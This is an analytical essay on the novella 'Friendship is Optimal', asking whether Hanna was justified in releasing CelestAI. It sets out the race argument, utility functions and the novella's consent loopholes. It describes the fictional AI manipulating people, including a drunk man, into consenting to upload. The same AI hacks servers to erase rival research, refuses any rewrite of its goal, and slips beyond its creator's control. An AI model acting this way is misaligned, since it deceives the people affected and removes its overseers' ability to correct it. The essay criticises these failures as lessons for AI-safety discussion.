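# Hanna's decision to release CelestAI in Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal"

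## The story and Hanna's part in it

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is a science-fiction novella by the pseudonymous author Iceman. It is fan fiction of the animated series *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, which follows talking ponies in the land of Equestria. In the novella, Hanna, who heads a games company and is a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, builds an AI to run an online game set in Equestria. The AI appears to players as Princess Celestia, Equestria's ruler, and is called CelestAI. Hanna gives it a single goal, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI becomes far more capable than any human, moves nearly all of humanity into the game, and then starts taking the universe apart to build more computers.

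Hanna releases CelestAI partly because she fears that someone else will build a worse AI. One can judge her choice, like any decision, by what she knew at the time and what else she could have done, both of which depend on the details of the plot.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and the risks of AI, helped Iceman edit the draft. The story then came out in instalments on the fan-fiction site FIMFiction from mid-November 2012. Bukal, a LessWrong reader who sent comments, advised Iceman to try the text on My Little Pony fans from outside the forum and see which ideas needed more explaining. The advice mattered because Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI research and safety, according to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, an entry in a wiki where volunteers catalogue the devices of fiction. Still, a companion page, TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*,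 records that some readers needed telling that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment, and the essayist Gwern, in *MLP*, found readers evenly split over whether its world was a utopia or a dystopia.

Iceman wrote only this one story but gave other people permission to set theirs in the same world, and many did. Ponyfeather Publishing (2021) wanted to print the novella, but it was shorter than the press's 50,000-word minimum, so the press put together an anthology of fifteen works by fifteen authors, with a new preface by Iceman. The stories by other authors don't show what Hanna was thinking in the original.

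### From Loki to Equestria Online

The novella is set in a slightly altered version of the recent past. According to TV Tropes, its history diverges from ours in the early 2000s, when researchers create advanced AI some thirty years ahead of schedule. Hanna is a leading expert in that field, and other programmers can read copies of her research on websites.

Hanna's company, Hofvarpnir Studios, is named after a magical horse in Norse mythology and makes only two games. For the first, "The Fall of Asgard", she builds an AI called Loki. The developers shut it down when it begins to show signs of wanting to take over the world.

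This small episode matters more in light of the novella's later events. Hanna has seen an AI made for entertainment in her own studio try to gain power that nobody meant it to have, which gives her reason to fear what other developers might build. She has also seen a shutdown work, which could leave her too confident that she would catch the next failure in time. The plot summary doesn't show which of these lessons influenced her more.

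The idea for the second game comes from Hasbro, the toy company that owns My Little Pony. The new series has drawn an unexpectedly large audience, and Hasbro wants to sell them an official online game. The executive who pitches it to Hofvarpnir stresses the novelty of a game that is not mainly about killing everything in sight. Hofvarpnir gets the contract largely because it is skilled at procedural generation, in which a program creates a game's places and events by rule, so designers don't have to make each one by hand. Hanna loved My Little Pony as a child.

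Work on the game, Equestria Online, begins around the middle of 2011, and it reaches the public by the end of the year. Before its release, James, a friend of one of the main characters, reasonably doubts that a licensed game made so fast can be any good. A few months is very little time to design a general-purpose artificial mind, so Hanna most likely already had most of one and needed somewhere to put it. This is an inference from the dates, but it fits TV Tropes' description of Hanna as someone who regards CelestAI's development as urgent.

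### Emigration

At first the public sees an unusually good game. CelestAI plays every character the players meet and improvises the dialogue, though many players do not realise that an AI is behind it. It steers their behaviour with badges and scores, which have no value except that people like to see a number go up. A lonely student named David stands up for a shy unicorn called Butterscotch, one of CelestAI's characters, and becomes attached to her.

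Then CelestAI invents uploading, which copies a person's mind into a computer and, in the story, destroys the body. The characters call it emigrating to Equestria. The emigrant wakes up as a pony, with a mind changed enough that four legs feel natural and other ponies look attractive. CelestAI negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer the procedure. Lars, who has made a lot of money from the game and thinks ponies are for girls, dislikes the deal but accepts it for the profit and the credit.

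Many of the first emigrants are terminally ill. CelestAI then turns to healthy people, for instance at its "Equestria Experience" centres. It needs each person's consent, but it knows enough psychology to get almost anyone to give it. With David, it plays on his failures in love. Lars agrees after one virtual beer, though according to TV Tropes the text suggests that CelestAI put much more alcohol than that into his blood.

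Each departure makes others more likely. People in essential but unrewarding jobs have every reason to go, and life gets worse for those who depended on them. Lars complains that his fortune buys less and less. Suicide bombers attack centres in Afghanistan and achieve nothing. Bukal thought readers new to the subject would wonder why neither Lars nor anybody else ever tries to switch CelestAI off. His own answer was that CelestAI would have made itself invulnerable to human technology before doing anything likely to anger people.

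CelestAI also makes sure no other AI will equal it. When it discovers other researchers working on their own AIs, it breaks into every website it can find that hosts Hanna's research, deletes the files, and persuades as many programmers with the relevant knowledge as it can to emigrate.

Hanna emigrates too, and lives in the world she designed, in the care of the AI she made. Most people become ordinary ponies, but she becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister and fellow ruler in the television series. According to TV Tropes, the text strongly implies that she and CelestAI become lovers.

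Outside, the human population dwindles away over a few decades. The last man on Earth refuses to upload and dies. Soon afterwards CelestAI begins to convert the planet into computing hardware, together with every animal and plant still on it. The rest of the solar system follows, then the Milky Way, and CelestAI sends copies of itself to other galaxies to carry on. It cannot travel faster than light, so this takes an immense time, and Equestria runs for hundreds of millions of years with most of its inhabitants showing no sign of boredom. (They can ask to have boredom removed.)

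CelestAI's program defines what counts as human, and that definition determines what happens to alien life. One six-limbed species in a distant galaxy happens to qualify, so CelestAI talks its members into uploading. CelestAI breaks down other intelligent species for material, along with their planets, because they fall outside the definition.

### The kind of AI the story assumes

Iceman's plot depends on the idea that an advanced AI would be a single, self-improving program with a fixed goal, and that once it worked, it would be so far ahead of everyone that nobody could undo its effects.

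The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes so that the AI can choose the action with the best expected score. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the AI takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. An action with a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 points, and otherwise nothing, has an expected score of 90. It beats an action that is certain to bring 80.

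CelestAI's score depends on the actual state of the world, not on what CelestAI believes about it. Bukal made this point on LessWrong about "Clippy", the forum's stock example of an AI that wants only paperclips. Clippy's utility is the number of paperclips that exist, so learning of paperclips it had not known about adds nothing. CelestAI likewise has to change the world to raise its score, and uploading is an excellent way to do so. Once it can read a mind completely, it can measure that mind's satisfaction and raise that figure towards its theoretical maximum. After his upload, David notices that an intellectual breakthrough earns him four times as many points as a very good night with a partner, and wonders whether it really made him four times as happy.

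A utility function also determines what the AI will ignore. If a forest or an alien city adds nothing to the score, its only use to CelestAI is as raw material for more computing power, which lets it satisfy more values. CelestAI can therefore end up dismantling galaxies without hating anything in them.

CelestAI's power comes from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier, so progress can start slowly and then accelerate sharply. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a science-fiction author's note on the novella, calls such a program a "seed AI" and observes that other people in the story are trying to make one. CelestAI starts on ordinary commercial hardware and later invents uploading and matter-converting machines that no human engineer could have built. TV Tropes nonetheless attributes most of CelestAI's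 success to speed of thought and knowledge of human psychology, with advanced technology helping only occasionally.

CelestAI's goal and its runaway growth together mean that the first AI of this kind to succeed determines the future. CelestAI can prevent any rival from appearing, and it will not let anyone rewrite its goal, since a CelestAI with a different goal would satisfy fewer values through friendship and ponies. Everyone therefore lives under whatever Hanna wrote before release, including any mistakes, which she cannot patch afterwards as an ordinary software company would.

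Iceman later came to doubt this picture as a forecast. In the LessWrong comments gathered in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, Iceman, by then a long-time donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group that had done much to spread such ideas), criticised the expectation that AI would arrive as a system with a utility function that bootstraps itself. Iceman wrote that deep learning systems "don't look like they FOOM", using the forum's word for runaway self-improvement. Another commenter replied that this had not yet been tested, because runaway self-improvement could not begin until AI systems could develop their own software without close human help. The dispute affects whether Hanna's reasoning applies to the real world, but not what she should have done in the story, where the picture is true.

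### What Hanna foresaw

TV Tropes lists Hanna under a heading for characters who do evil without realising it, on the reading that she does not grasp what a fully autonomous AI will lead to. But it also says the text hints that she mostly does understand, and that she chooses CelestAI as the best outcome available before a more hostile AI wins.

Hanna reportedly wants an AI that satisfies customers and bears nobody any malice, and she also wants to prevent a badly designed AI from destroying humanity. TV Tropes gives the second motive as one of her main reasons for creating CelestAI. That motive rules out the possibility that she thought she was only writing game software and was surprised when it acted outside the game, because an AI that could only run Equestria Online could not protect humanity from another AI.

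In one passage of the novella, Hanna dreams of CelestAI "figuring out some core physical law and becoming omnipotent immediately", then scolds herself for "magical thinking", since a program running on ordinary electronics is so unlikely to find a way to "hack physics". She dismisses only this shortcut. The thought that CelestAI might become enormously powerful by slower means does not seem to trouble her, and the daydream reads more like a hope than a fear. TV Tropes identifies the passage as a nod to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an earlier novel about a computer that gains control over physical reality, and an author's joke is weak evidence of what a character expects. Still, Hanna would hardly scold herself for this daydream if she expected CelestAI to stay inside a game.

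The rules on consent are harder to interpret. CelestAI may not upload people or alter their minds unless they agree. If Hanna wrote a rule explicitly about uploading before release, she expected uploading, and the emigration of humanity cannot have been a complete surprise to her. But CelestAI invents the procedure, and Hanna may have written only a general rule about consent that CelestAI later applied to it.

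The argument that Hanna didn't foresee the danger is strongest for the end of the story, when CelestAI consumes the universe. TV Tropes says this happens because Hanna "forgot to consider this" when she wrote CelestAI's limits, and describes the safeguards as only mostly right. Eldraeverse similarly treats the novella as a perfect example of what follows when the maker of a godlike AI gets only the tiniest detail wrong. These are readers' interpretations, but they are plausible. Hanna was already writing restrictions, and one that protected other intelligent species would have been an obvious addition for anybody who saw the danger to them.

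Hanna's emigration and her contentment as Luna are weak evidence of what she believed when she released CelestAI. A defender of the second reading could take her emigration as approval and say that she got what she had planned, but she chose to emigrate after the release, when CelestAI was talking to everyone. Bukal admired how the story shows that people who converse with a superintelligence, even casually, probably come away in whatever state of mind it wanted, and that has to include Hanna.

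The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Hanna could have foreseen one part of the outcome and missed another. She very probably knew that she was handing the future to CelestAI, and meant to. She may well have expected people to end up living in Equestria. There is almost no evidence that she foresaw the destruction of everything outside CelestAI's definition of a human being, and the word "mostly" in the more generous reading allows for her having missed this.

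## Whether fear of other developers justified building CelestAI

Readers can reconstruct Hanna's reasoning from the motives that TV Tropes gives her. It is a race argument, the argument that a careful developer should build a dangerous technology first because a less careful one otherwise will. It has five premises:

1. Other people can build an AI as powerful as CelestAI.
2. One of them will do so soon.
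3. Theirs will be worse than hers.
4. The first such AI to succeed decides the future.
5. CelestAI is good enough to release now.

Hanna's justification depends on all five premises. If nobody else can build such an AI, there is no race, and if nobody will do it soon, she has time for a better design. If other people's AIs would be as good as hers, she gains nothing by building hers first. And if the first AI doesn't determine everything that follows, somebody can repair a bad start.

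### The rivals

Iceman's novella makes it plausible that people other than Hanna could build a dangerous AI. According to TV Tropes, a depressed programmer in the story accidentally creates an AI that is about to unleash an artificial plague that would force every human face into a rictus resembling a smile. CelestAI destroys it, along with other badly programmed AIs. If one programmer can get that far by accident, building a dangerous AI doesn't require Hanna's studio or talent.

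The smile probably alludes to a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Hibbard had proposed building AIs that want people to be happy and that learn what happiness looks like partly from smiling faces. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a goal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a very poor implementation that couldn't make distinctions any human would find trivial.

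*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defended the objection. Suppose a program learns a rule that correctly sorts photographs of smiling and unsmiling people. Many rules would sort them equally well and differ only on things that appear in none of the photographs, such as a molecule-sized smiley face. Nobody sees the difference until the program is powerful enough to make such things, and then it makes whichever kind is easiest to make. The smile AI has a cruder version of the same fault. Its maker presumably wanted happy people, but it found a way to produce smiles without happiness.

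This gives Hanna a reason to expect bad results even from developers who mean well. Yudkowsky was blunter, calling most developers "utterly unsuited to the task". But the problem is hard for any developer, including Hanna. Her expertise improves her odds, though nobody in the story can measure by how much.

The fact that CelestAI removed its rivals doesn't show that they were all bad. CelestAI would remove a good rival as readily as a bad one, because an AI that satisfied people without ponies would still be in its way. Somebody may have been working on a better AI than CelestAI, but that doesn't defeat Hanna's argument, which requires only that one bad rival would have finished first.

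How soon that would have happened is much less clear. CelestAI deals with the rivals after being released, and TV Tropes doesn't date the smile AI, which might have appeared a year later or ten. Elf M.'s Goodreads review (2018) describes the timing in a way that weakens Hanna's case. In this account, she invents a general AI, realises that only the military would pay for it, and goes into games instead, using crippled versions to generate worlds for players to fight in. She releases the full system when Hasbro asks for a friendlier kind of game.

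A reader's summary is weak evidence, but if it is right, Hanna held the full system back throughout an earlier game and stopped waiting when a suitable contract came along. The summary mentions no rival close to finishing. It does support her case slightly, because an army willing to pay for such an AI will probably find a less scrupulous developer eventually.

The smile AI can't justify Hanna's decision, because she didn't know about it in 2011. She did know about Loki, the game AI that she had to shut down. Iceman has since argued on LessWrong for a demanding standard, borrowed from computer security, under which nobody is justified in believing in a danger without an example of it. Loki is such an example for power-seeking AI in general, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular competitor was about to succeed.

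Another commenter, niplav, doubted the standard because cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15 into 3 × 5. By that looser standard, Hanna was right to worry early. But releasing CelestAI was irreversible, so it required better evidence than the cryptographers' precautions, which they could drop if the threat came to nothing.

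The novella leaves little doubt that the first AI to succeed decides the future. Success here means getting beyond the reach of an off switch, which Loki never did, since its developers shut it down. Hanna therefore can't let a worse developer win and clean up afterwards.

### Her research and her money

Hanna created some of the danger herself, because her research is on public websites and helps other people build an AI like CelestAI. CelestAI later goes to great trouble to delete the research and to draw away the programmers who understand it. That effort would make little sense if rivals could do equally well without her work.

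A defender can reply that the research was already public by 2011 and that Hanna had to decide with that in mind. She could have stopped publishing and asked the websites to take her papers down, but copies would have survived. CelestAI has to hack the servers to reach the papers. On this view, Hanna's earlier openness strengthens the case for release because it makes a rival's victory more likely.

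This result is uncomfortable, because nobody should become entitled to do something drastic by first creating the emergency. We can avoid it by judging the two acts separately. Releasing CelestAI might have been Hanna's best remaining option in 2011, but publishing her work would still have been a mistake, at least if she had any idea when she published of what it made possible. She can't claim that other people forced the race on her.

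If deleting the research and removing the experts, as CelestAI did, was enough to end the race, Hanna might also have built an AI to do only that, then taken her time over everything else. But a program able to break into servers everywhere and talk programmers out of their careers already has most of what makes CelestAI dangerous. Hanna would have had to trust it to stop when the job was done, and her experience with Loki gave her little reason to.

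TV Tropes instead criticizes Hanna for tunnel vision. It argues that she is so convinced of the urgency that she fails to see she is rich enough to develop any AI she thinks necessary, without limiting it to friendship and ponies. The natural reply is that her wealth doesn't give her more time. If a rival might finish next year, releasing an AI that already exists makes more sense than spending three more years on a better one.

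Fear of other developers might justify building an AI quickly instead of spending years on a complete redesign, but it doesn't justify putting ponies in CelestAI's goal. Leaving them out would not have delayed Hanna, since "satisfy people's values" is a shorter instruction than the one she wrote. Hasbro's contract explains the ponies, but Hanna was rich enough to turn it down.

### Releasing against waiting

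A small calculation shows how the premises trade off against each other. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the novella.

Give the future that an ideal AI would bring a score of 1, human extinction a score of 0, and CelestAI's world a score of *c*, somewhere between them. Hanna can release CelestAI now, with a chance *q* that the release fails and everybody dies. Or she can wait and work on a more careful design. If she waits, a rival wins with probability *p* and everybody dies. If no rival wins, her later design works with probability *g* and brings the ideal future, and otherwise everybody dies. The expected scores are:

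Release: (1 − *q*) × *c*

Wait: (1 − *p*) × *g*

Releasing is better when (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*)*c*/*g*

Now suppose the release has a 20 per cent chance of failing (*q* = 0.2) and the later design has an 80 per cent chance of working (*g* = 0.8).

| Score of CelestAI's world (*c*) | Expected score of releasing | Release if a rival's chance (*p*) is above |
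|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 |

Someone who finds Equestria barely better than extinction should release CelestAI only if a rival developer is more than 90 per cent likely to win, but that threshold falls to 20 per cent for someone who finds Equestria four-fifths as good as the ideal.

We can use the same numbers to define "soon". Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning in each year that Hanna waits. The chance that a rival wins within *n* years is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 41 per cent after five years and 65 per cent after ten. If *c* is 0.4, Hanna can work on the better design for up to eight years and still do better than if she released now. The limit is two years if *c* is 0.8 and twenty-one if it is 0.1.

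The verdict depends heavily on how good CelestAI's world is, and readers disagree widely about that. One anonymous Goodreads reviewer wrote in 2015 that it was a far better future than almost anything remotely plausible. Sundararaman R., in a 2017 Goodreads review, couldn't see it as utopian in any sense and compared it to the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*. Elf M. called it "pretty much the nicest nursing home in the universe", which seems to fall between those two views.

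In the LessWrong comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern's 2022 story about an AI takeover, the commenter jbash said that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome and that the most likely outcome might well be worse. This is weaker than claiming that CelestAI's world is good. Someone could agree with jbash and still put *c* at 0.3, because a world can be better than most of the alternatives and still fall far short of what a careful design would achieve.

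All these scores leave out the aliens that CelestAI breaks down for material. If they count for enough, *c* could be negative, and then the threshold rises above 1 and no rival is likely enough to justify release. (A rival that also dismantled the galaxies would deserve a negative score too, so the comparison would need new numbers at both ends.)

The calculation is too favorable to Hanna in one respect, because it assumes that any rival's victory would mean extinction. The smile plague would be horrible, but TV Tropes doesn't describe it as fatal, and another rival's AI might have been mediocre. If rivals' worlds score 0.2 on average and *c* is 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.8.

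The 20 per cent chance of failure may also be too low. Eldraeverse judged that humanity in the novella got "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with everybody else who tampers with godlike AI. If Hanna's partial success was luck, her chance of failure when she released CelestAI was higher than the outcome suggests.

Loki is the obvious reason to raise the threshold. An expert whose last AI showed signs of wanting to take over the world should hesitate to release a stronger one. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent and *c* stays at 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

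But Hanna would design the later AI too. If Loki shows that she is bad at designing AI, the later design's chance of working should also fall, and if it falls to 50 per cent, the threshold drops back to 0.6. Loki counts against release only to the extent that waiting would have made her a better designer, say by giving other experts time to check her work. That seems likely. She was already publishing, so there were people who could have read a design and found its flaws.

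### Iceman's second thoughts

In the story, Hanna can rely on a self-improving AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. In a November 2023 post, Iceman said that real AI systems look nothing like CelestAI. On LessWrong, Iceman expressed doubts about both runaway growth and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Iceman saw no sign that this method would produce a treacherous turn.

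If Iceman was right on both points, the race argument is much weaker outside the novella. An AI that grows slowly enough for people to follow wouldn't necessarily decide the future, and people would tend to notice a careless developer's mistakes in time to fix them.

Someone replied to Iceman on LessWrong that runaway growth had to wait until AI systems could develop their own software. That was fair at the time, since they lacked this ability, but it quickly became outdated. Models now work as agents that carry out long programming jobs with little supervision.

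Iceman's doubt about runaway growth is therefore less reassuring now. An AI that can carry out long programming jobs can do some of the work of building its successor, so it is plausible again that somebody will build a very powerful system soon. Such an AI also lends some support to the premise that other people can build one, since a developer short of expert programmers can have AI do part of the work.

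There is less evidence for the claim that the first one wins. A developer with good programming agents may get ahead of a rival, but the lead shrinks or disappears once the rival has similar help. In the story, CelestAI's lead over every competitor is permanent. Another Goodreads reviewer, Stonkus McDonkus, objected in 2020 that the plot assumes an AI can improve itself beyond what its designers envisioned, obtain the resources it needs, and master technologies that no human can, including uploading. Agents that write software make self-improvement more plausible, but they are hardly evidence for the other two assumptions.

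The skill of these agents is also no guide to whether other people's AIs will be worse, or whether a developer's own is good enough. Iceman's point about real systems still holds here, and it makes the race argument harder to use. Hanna wrote CelestAI's goal herself and could read it before release, whereas developers today train their models on examples and feedback, then have to infer from the models' behaviour what goals, if any, the training produced.

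## The goal, the limits and the choice of a game

Hanna herself wrote the most important part of CelestAI, all the code that defines what people are and gives it the goal of satisfying their needs, while Hofvarpnir's other programmers worked on the game. *Глава 2. Мощности*, a Russian translation of the novella's second chapter, describes her thoughts about this code during the first test on ordinary players. She is sure of her work, but knows that her confidence means nothing, because people overrate their own abilities. She also knows that CelestAI will do what she programmed, even if that differs from what she wanted. Even so, she would bet the world that she got it right.

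Hanna understood the general danger before she released CelestAI. Most of her limits later failed in the way she had feared, with CelestAI following their wording while evading their purpose.

### The goal

Iceman's summary of the story, in a list of LessWrong posts headed by *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), describes an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies".

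"Values" is a much better target than the smiles that the depressed programmer's AI pursued, because it allows for people who want something other than pleasure. When David arrives in Equestria, CelestAI has given him perfect control of his four legs, but he doesn't know how to use his unicorn horn and has to learn magic from scratch. TV Tropes attributes this to David valuing the chance to start from nothing.

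But some people value terrible things, and CelestAI doesn't judge those values. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts, credits Iceman with pointing out that CelestAI would satisfy a serial killer by designing ponies to be perfect victims, some of whom enjoy it. CelestAI gives the ponies it creates the same weight as humans, but this doesn't necessarily protect them, because it also chooses what they want and can therefore satisfy both the killer and the victim.

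CelestAI can do something similar to people. It is allowed to alter a mind if the person wants the change at some fundamental level and agrees in speech or writing, so it can raise its score by changing what somebody wants. It could do this to Hanna too. As Luna, she values few things more than not having made a dreadful mistake, and TV Tropes remarks that CelestAI can handle that. A false belief that all went well wouldn't strictly satisfy a value about what really happened, but CelestAI could get her to agree to care less about it.

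The words "through friendship and ponies" fitted CelestAI to Hasbro's product. They restrict the means it uses but not how much of the universe it uses them on, though they may have seemed to confine it to a game. CelestAI takes the words seriously, and a running joke in the novella has it constantly amending its statements to add the phrase.

Hanna comes close to questioning this choice. When she tells herself that the world depends on launching Equestria Online, a mocking voice in her head replies that she only thinks so because she loved ponies as a little girl, and she silences it without answering.

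### Who counts as human

CelestAI needs a definition of a human to know whose values to satisfy. An emigrant has hooves and runs on a computer, so a definition based on bodies would have excluded people once they uploaded. TV Tropes infers that Hanna's definition depends on the structure of the brain. Her definition worked as she needed on Earth, since CelestAI keeps looking after emigrants once their bodies are gone.

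One can write the goal as a sum. If H is the set of minds that meet the definition and s(*i*) is how well CelestAI has satisfied mind *i*, then

U = Σ s(*i*), for every *i* in H

If CelestAI reaches an inhabited planet and the inhabitants' brains fit the definition, they belong to H, and it can score by satisfying any of their values. The consent rule also covers them, so CelestAI has to talk them into uploading. This happens to the six-limbed species. CelestAI remarks that most people wouldn't call them human, but it goes by the definition in its program.

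If the brains don't fit, the inhabitants' happiness adds nothing to the sum, and the consent rule doesn't cover them. Their planet can still be made into computing hardware. Leaving the planet alone scores zero, and nothing in the sum counts against breaking it down, so CelestAI breaks it down for even a minute gain.

Hanna used one definition, H, to decide both whom CelestAI should serve and whom it must not harm. Widening H to include all intelligent beings would save their lives, but CelestAI would then set about turning every one of them into a pony. Hanna could instead have kept a narrow definition for service and used a separate, very broad one for harm. If the broad definition included too much, CelestAI would merely leave alone some planets it could safely have used, and it already has enough resources to run Equestria adequately while its probes are travelling.

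Hanna could have given CelestAI a far more respectable goal than one involving ponies and still destroyed the aliens, unless she also forbade it to take what other beings need to live. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that utilitarianism, a moral theory many people hold, would in principle also lead an agent with enough power to kill everyone and turn their atoms into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

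### Consent, coercion and Lars

CelestAI must get spoken or written consent before it uploads anyone, and a separate rule forbids it from directly coercing people. Hanna presumably wanted nobody to lose their body against their will. The rules do limit CelestAI somewhat. When the last man on Earth refuses to upload, CelestAI lets him die unconverted, even though it could surely have overpowered him.

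Lars is an easier target. He handles the business side of Hofvarpnir, and the emigration CelestAI started has already made his fortune nearly useless. At an Equestria Experience centre, a furious restaurant owner smashes a statue with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan. CelestAI also forces Lars to visit a centre to talk to it, then enrages him by calling him by his pony name, Hoppy Times.

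Lars objects that manipulating events until people upload amounts to coercion. CelestAI disagrees, because its program's definition of coercion does not include putting people in situations where their own choices make uploading more likely.

Lars is drunk from beer, and probably from extra alcohol in his blood. He says words that count as consent, and CelestAI uploads him.

Lars spends a miserable first month in Equestria. He learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony, but that he would have refused at first if he had known. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the alteration. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it has done so. He then asks for the alteration, and CelestAI makes it.

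CelestAI broke none of Hanna's rules here. The rules required Lars's consent, but they didn't require him to be sober or to understand what he was agreeing to. By most legal and ethical standards, he didn't consent.

The rule also sets no limit on how often CelestAI can ask again after a refusal, and a single yes is final. TV Tropes points out that a yes given in anger or frustration counts, and that CelestAI will never stop trying. If a determined person has only a 1 per cent chance of agreeing each day, the chance of at least one yes within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent.

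Eldraeverse would have wanted "rather tighter consent rules", along with ethical constraints. Hanna could have required people to be sober, wait a month and confirm, but requiring them to be informed is harder. Some readers believe that everyone who emigrates dies and leaves behind a copy that doesn't know it is one. Other writers in the shared world try to avoid this by having CelestAI transfer the brain one neuron at a time while the person stays awake. A fair explanation would have to include that dispute, and CelestAI would be the one giving it.

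Taking the job away from CelestAI would have been better. A doctor or magistrate could question the person after a month without contact with CelestAI, and the upload would go ahead only if that official agreed. This would have caught Lars's case. But the safeguard works only while there are officials CelestAI hasn't persuaded, and CelestAI would have every reason to persuade them first.

### Truthful answers and the power to stop

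CelestAI says that it can tell Hofvarpnir's employees only things it believes to be true. If this is true, Hanna, its creator, can rely on its answers to her questions. The public has no such assurance, though CelestAI rarely lies to them, because people who caught it lying would stop trusting it.

The rule doesn't require CelestAI to volunteer anything, and a true answer can still be of little help. During the test, CelestAI asks Hanna how a computer's processor works. Hanna asks whether it means to build computers for itself. It replies that it possibly does, but that for now it is looking at ways to make its code run better. Within about 15 minutes, it proposes to design a tablet, the PonyPad, that every player will have to buy.

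Hanna has real control until she answers that request. CelestAI runs on servers that she allocates, and it is begging for more. It can rewrite its own code, but not well. Its first changes after she switched it on made it 0.7 per cent faster. Such gains compound, so seventy improvements of 1 per cent would double its speed (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). But it works partly by trial and error. Of the twenty changes it makes at once, eight slow it down, eight reverse those, and four bring a gain of 5 per cent.

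Hanna sees that once CelestAI has used the processor manuals to understand the machine, it can build its own software and hardware, and she will lose control of it for good. She already needs hours or days to follow its chains of reasoning, and she can't interpret the new ones appearing on her screen.

Hanna sends the manuals anyway, with a university textbook on processor design, and after a moment adds a couple of research papers that CelestAI didn't ask for. She does this because she thinks the Defense Department is playing with a power it doesn't understand and could wipe out humanity tomorrow or in ten years. So she has a particular competitor in mind, but her estimate of when it might do this is close to a guess.

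CelestAI pays the players almost no attention while it reads. Hanna notices but doesn't intervene because the players seem to be having fun. Fifteen minutes later, CelestAI reports that it is ten times faster and that graphics processors would make it another hundred times faster. Before this, one short conversation in the game had taken eight servers. With a thousandfold gain, a single machine could run about 125 such conversations, but CelestAI says this still won't meet its needs.

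That reply should have worried Hanna, because it implies that no amount of computing power would be enough for CelestAI. This is also her last chance to set conditions, since CelestAI still needs her to provide a cluster of 128 graphics processors for a week. Instead, she asks about the tablet's price and manufacturing cost. She has knowingly given up her power to stop CelestAI in exchange for only a faster launch.

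### What the game gave her and what it cost

The game's great advantage was that players reveal much about their values by what they do, including values they would describe badly if asked. In the test, one player picks an earth pony for its skill with herbs and then spends most of his time looking at plants. CelestAI guesses that he wants to gather or garden, and reshapes the landscape so that he will meet a teacher of those skills. If he isn't interested, it will try another guess. Before the test, CelestAI had practised only on specially prepared employees, and it is less certain of its predictions about ordinary people.

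The fifteen pairs of players who test the game are an unusual sample, though. Two of the players bump fists and shout that Fluttershy, a pony from the series, rules. An AI that learns about human values from people like these may well underestimate how many others would hate living as ponies.

Equestria Online also let Hanna release CelestAI to the public without explaining what it was. Hasbro's representative, Richard Peterson, doesn't much care how the technology works and is delighted that it cost so little. Customers would buy the PonyPad, hardware that CelestAI itself had designed, and bring it into their homes.

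Money is a weaker reason for choosing the game. When Hanna worries about profit, CelestAI asks her whether the tens of millions of dollars from "The Fall of Asgard" aren't enough. That supports TV Tropes' complaint that she could have paid for an AI without ponies. But she did need a cheaper way to run CelestAI, which wanted six servers for every pony when she couldn't afford one per pony.

In return, Hanna accepted Hasbro's theme and a price limit of $60 a game. *Equestria Online* had by then been in development for a little over a year, which is longer than TV Tropes' dates allow. Hanna is the one in a hurry in this scene. She regrets that the Defense Department gained a two-year lead while she worked on the Viking game, and she thinks it a miracle that she finished first. This is evidence against Elf M.'s account, in which Hanna already had a complete AI and kept a crippled version of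 it in her earlier game.

The worst consequence is that nobody checks her work. When she sends the manuals, she is with Lars, who is playing on his laptop, and Peterson, who is watching the players. Neither knows that she has just made a decision for the whole world, and neither has the expertise to question it.

### Other designs

**A goal without ponies** would have required only that Hanna use her own money and be willing to refuse Hasbro, or that she get a separate contract for a simpler game. People would then not have been given lives they had to be altered to enjoy. But CelestAI would still have wanted to upload everyone, and it would still have manipulated Lars and destroyed the aliens.

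Better wording has limits too. Conitzer, a computer scientist, imagines that ants were once able to align humans with their interests, and tells the story through the memoirs of humans aligned in various ways. None of the arrangements is completely satisfactory, because humans have options that no ant could have conceived of. Hanna's word "coercion" has this problem, since it covers threats and locked doors but fits badly when an AI can rearrange somebody's whole life until he asks for what the AI wanted.

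**A narrow AI to stop rivals** would have needed a definition of a rival, a list of permitted methods and a point at which to stop. Deleting Hanna's papers from public websites would hardly have stopped a military project with its own experts, so the AI would have had to sabotage a government. Even this narrow goal is unsafe, because the surest way to prevent anyone from building an AI is to get rid of everyone who could. Hanna would therefore have had to write the kind of limits she failed to write for CelestAI.

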